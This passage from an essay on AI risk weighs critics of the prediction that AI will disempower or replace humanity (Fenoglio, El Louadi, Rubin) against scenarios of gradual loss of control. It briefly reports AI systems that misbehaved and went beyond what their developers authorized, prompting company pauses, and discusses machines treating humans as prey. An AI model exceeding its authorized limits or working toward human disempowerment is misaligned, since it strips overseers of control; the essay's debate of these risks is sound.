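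The companies' pauses also followed visible accidents, which gradual disempowerment might never produce. If a reliable AI system replaces an accounts department, nothing has gone wrong from the employer's point of view, so there is no incident to prompt a pause. The fact that people stopped misbehaving systems is therefore weak evidence that they could restrain a system that behaves well and costs less than human workers.

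### Critics who reject the prediction

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that it is a category error to suppose that machines could replace human intelligence. Intelligence in the sense that matters, he argues, belongs to Brandom's game of giving and asking for reasons. When a chatbot answers a question, people decide whether the answer is correct and take the blame if they act on it and it is wrong. A more powerful chatbot would not change this, so no test result could refute his argument. He leaves open whether future institutions might give machines a place in this game.

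Fenoglio compares AI to cars, which took over many of the horse's roles without becoming anything like a horse. He thinks cars expanded what people could do without replacing the horse. The comparison is not very reassuring, because horses still exist but very few of them have work. An employer can replace a clerk with a machine that does the clerk's tasks, whether or not the machine is intelligent in Fenoglio's sense. He also argues that an aircraft without a pilot would be a fundamentally different kind of system, because nobody on board would be exercising judgement or taking responsibility. An airline might still decide to fly without a pilot. Fenoglio has identified something people would lose if machines took over their roles, but he has not given a reason to think machines won't take them over.

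El Louadi's political objection is that talk of superintelligence distracts the public from the power technology companies already have. He cites an estimate that four firms control 90% of computing capacity. He classes job losses, bias and the concentration of power as observable risks, and superintelligence as a speculative one. He is right that people should not neglect present harms because of a hypothetical future one. But in the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, job losses and concentrated power are the early stages of a wider loss of control, so the two kinds of risk are not always separate.

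El Louadi also described AI as a financial bubble in which revenues lagged far behind investment. The Business Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's annualized revenue exceeded 40 billion dollars, about twice its 2025 level. This weakens his point about revenue, though investors may still lose money.

Rubin did not rule out human extinction on technical grounds, because he thought nobody could know the limits of human ingenuity in advance. But in 2003 he called most of what Moravec and his allies proposed science fiction, and he described the danger from conscious machines as remote. Part of that judgement now looks mistaken, because he called a machine that could show the outward signs of a mind the "holy grail" of AI research, and chatbots now pass for human in conversation. Copying a person's mind into a machine is still science fiction. He also saw no natural point at which to stop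 improving computers, but the companies in 2026 stopped, at least briefly, when their systems went beyond what their developers had authorized.

Rubin's main argument concerns whether people ought to accept replacement, so technical progress does not weaken it. Moravec hoped that intelligent machines would treat people as their parents. Rubin replies that if evolution has no purpose except survival, the machines are more likely to treat people, their defeated competitors, as prey. Such machines would also differ so much from people that nobody could be confident their world would be better by human standards.

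Rubin accepts that humanity will eventually die out, if only because of a biological or astronomical change. But he writes that nothing in the theory of evolution requires a species to bring about its own end. Humanity can still have good reasons to delay its extinction, just as people have good reasons to see a doctor even though everyone dies.
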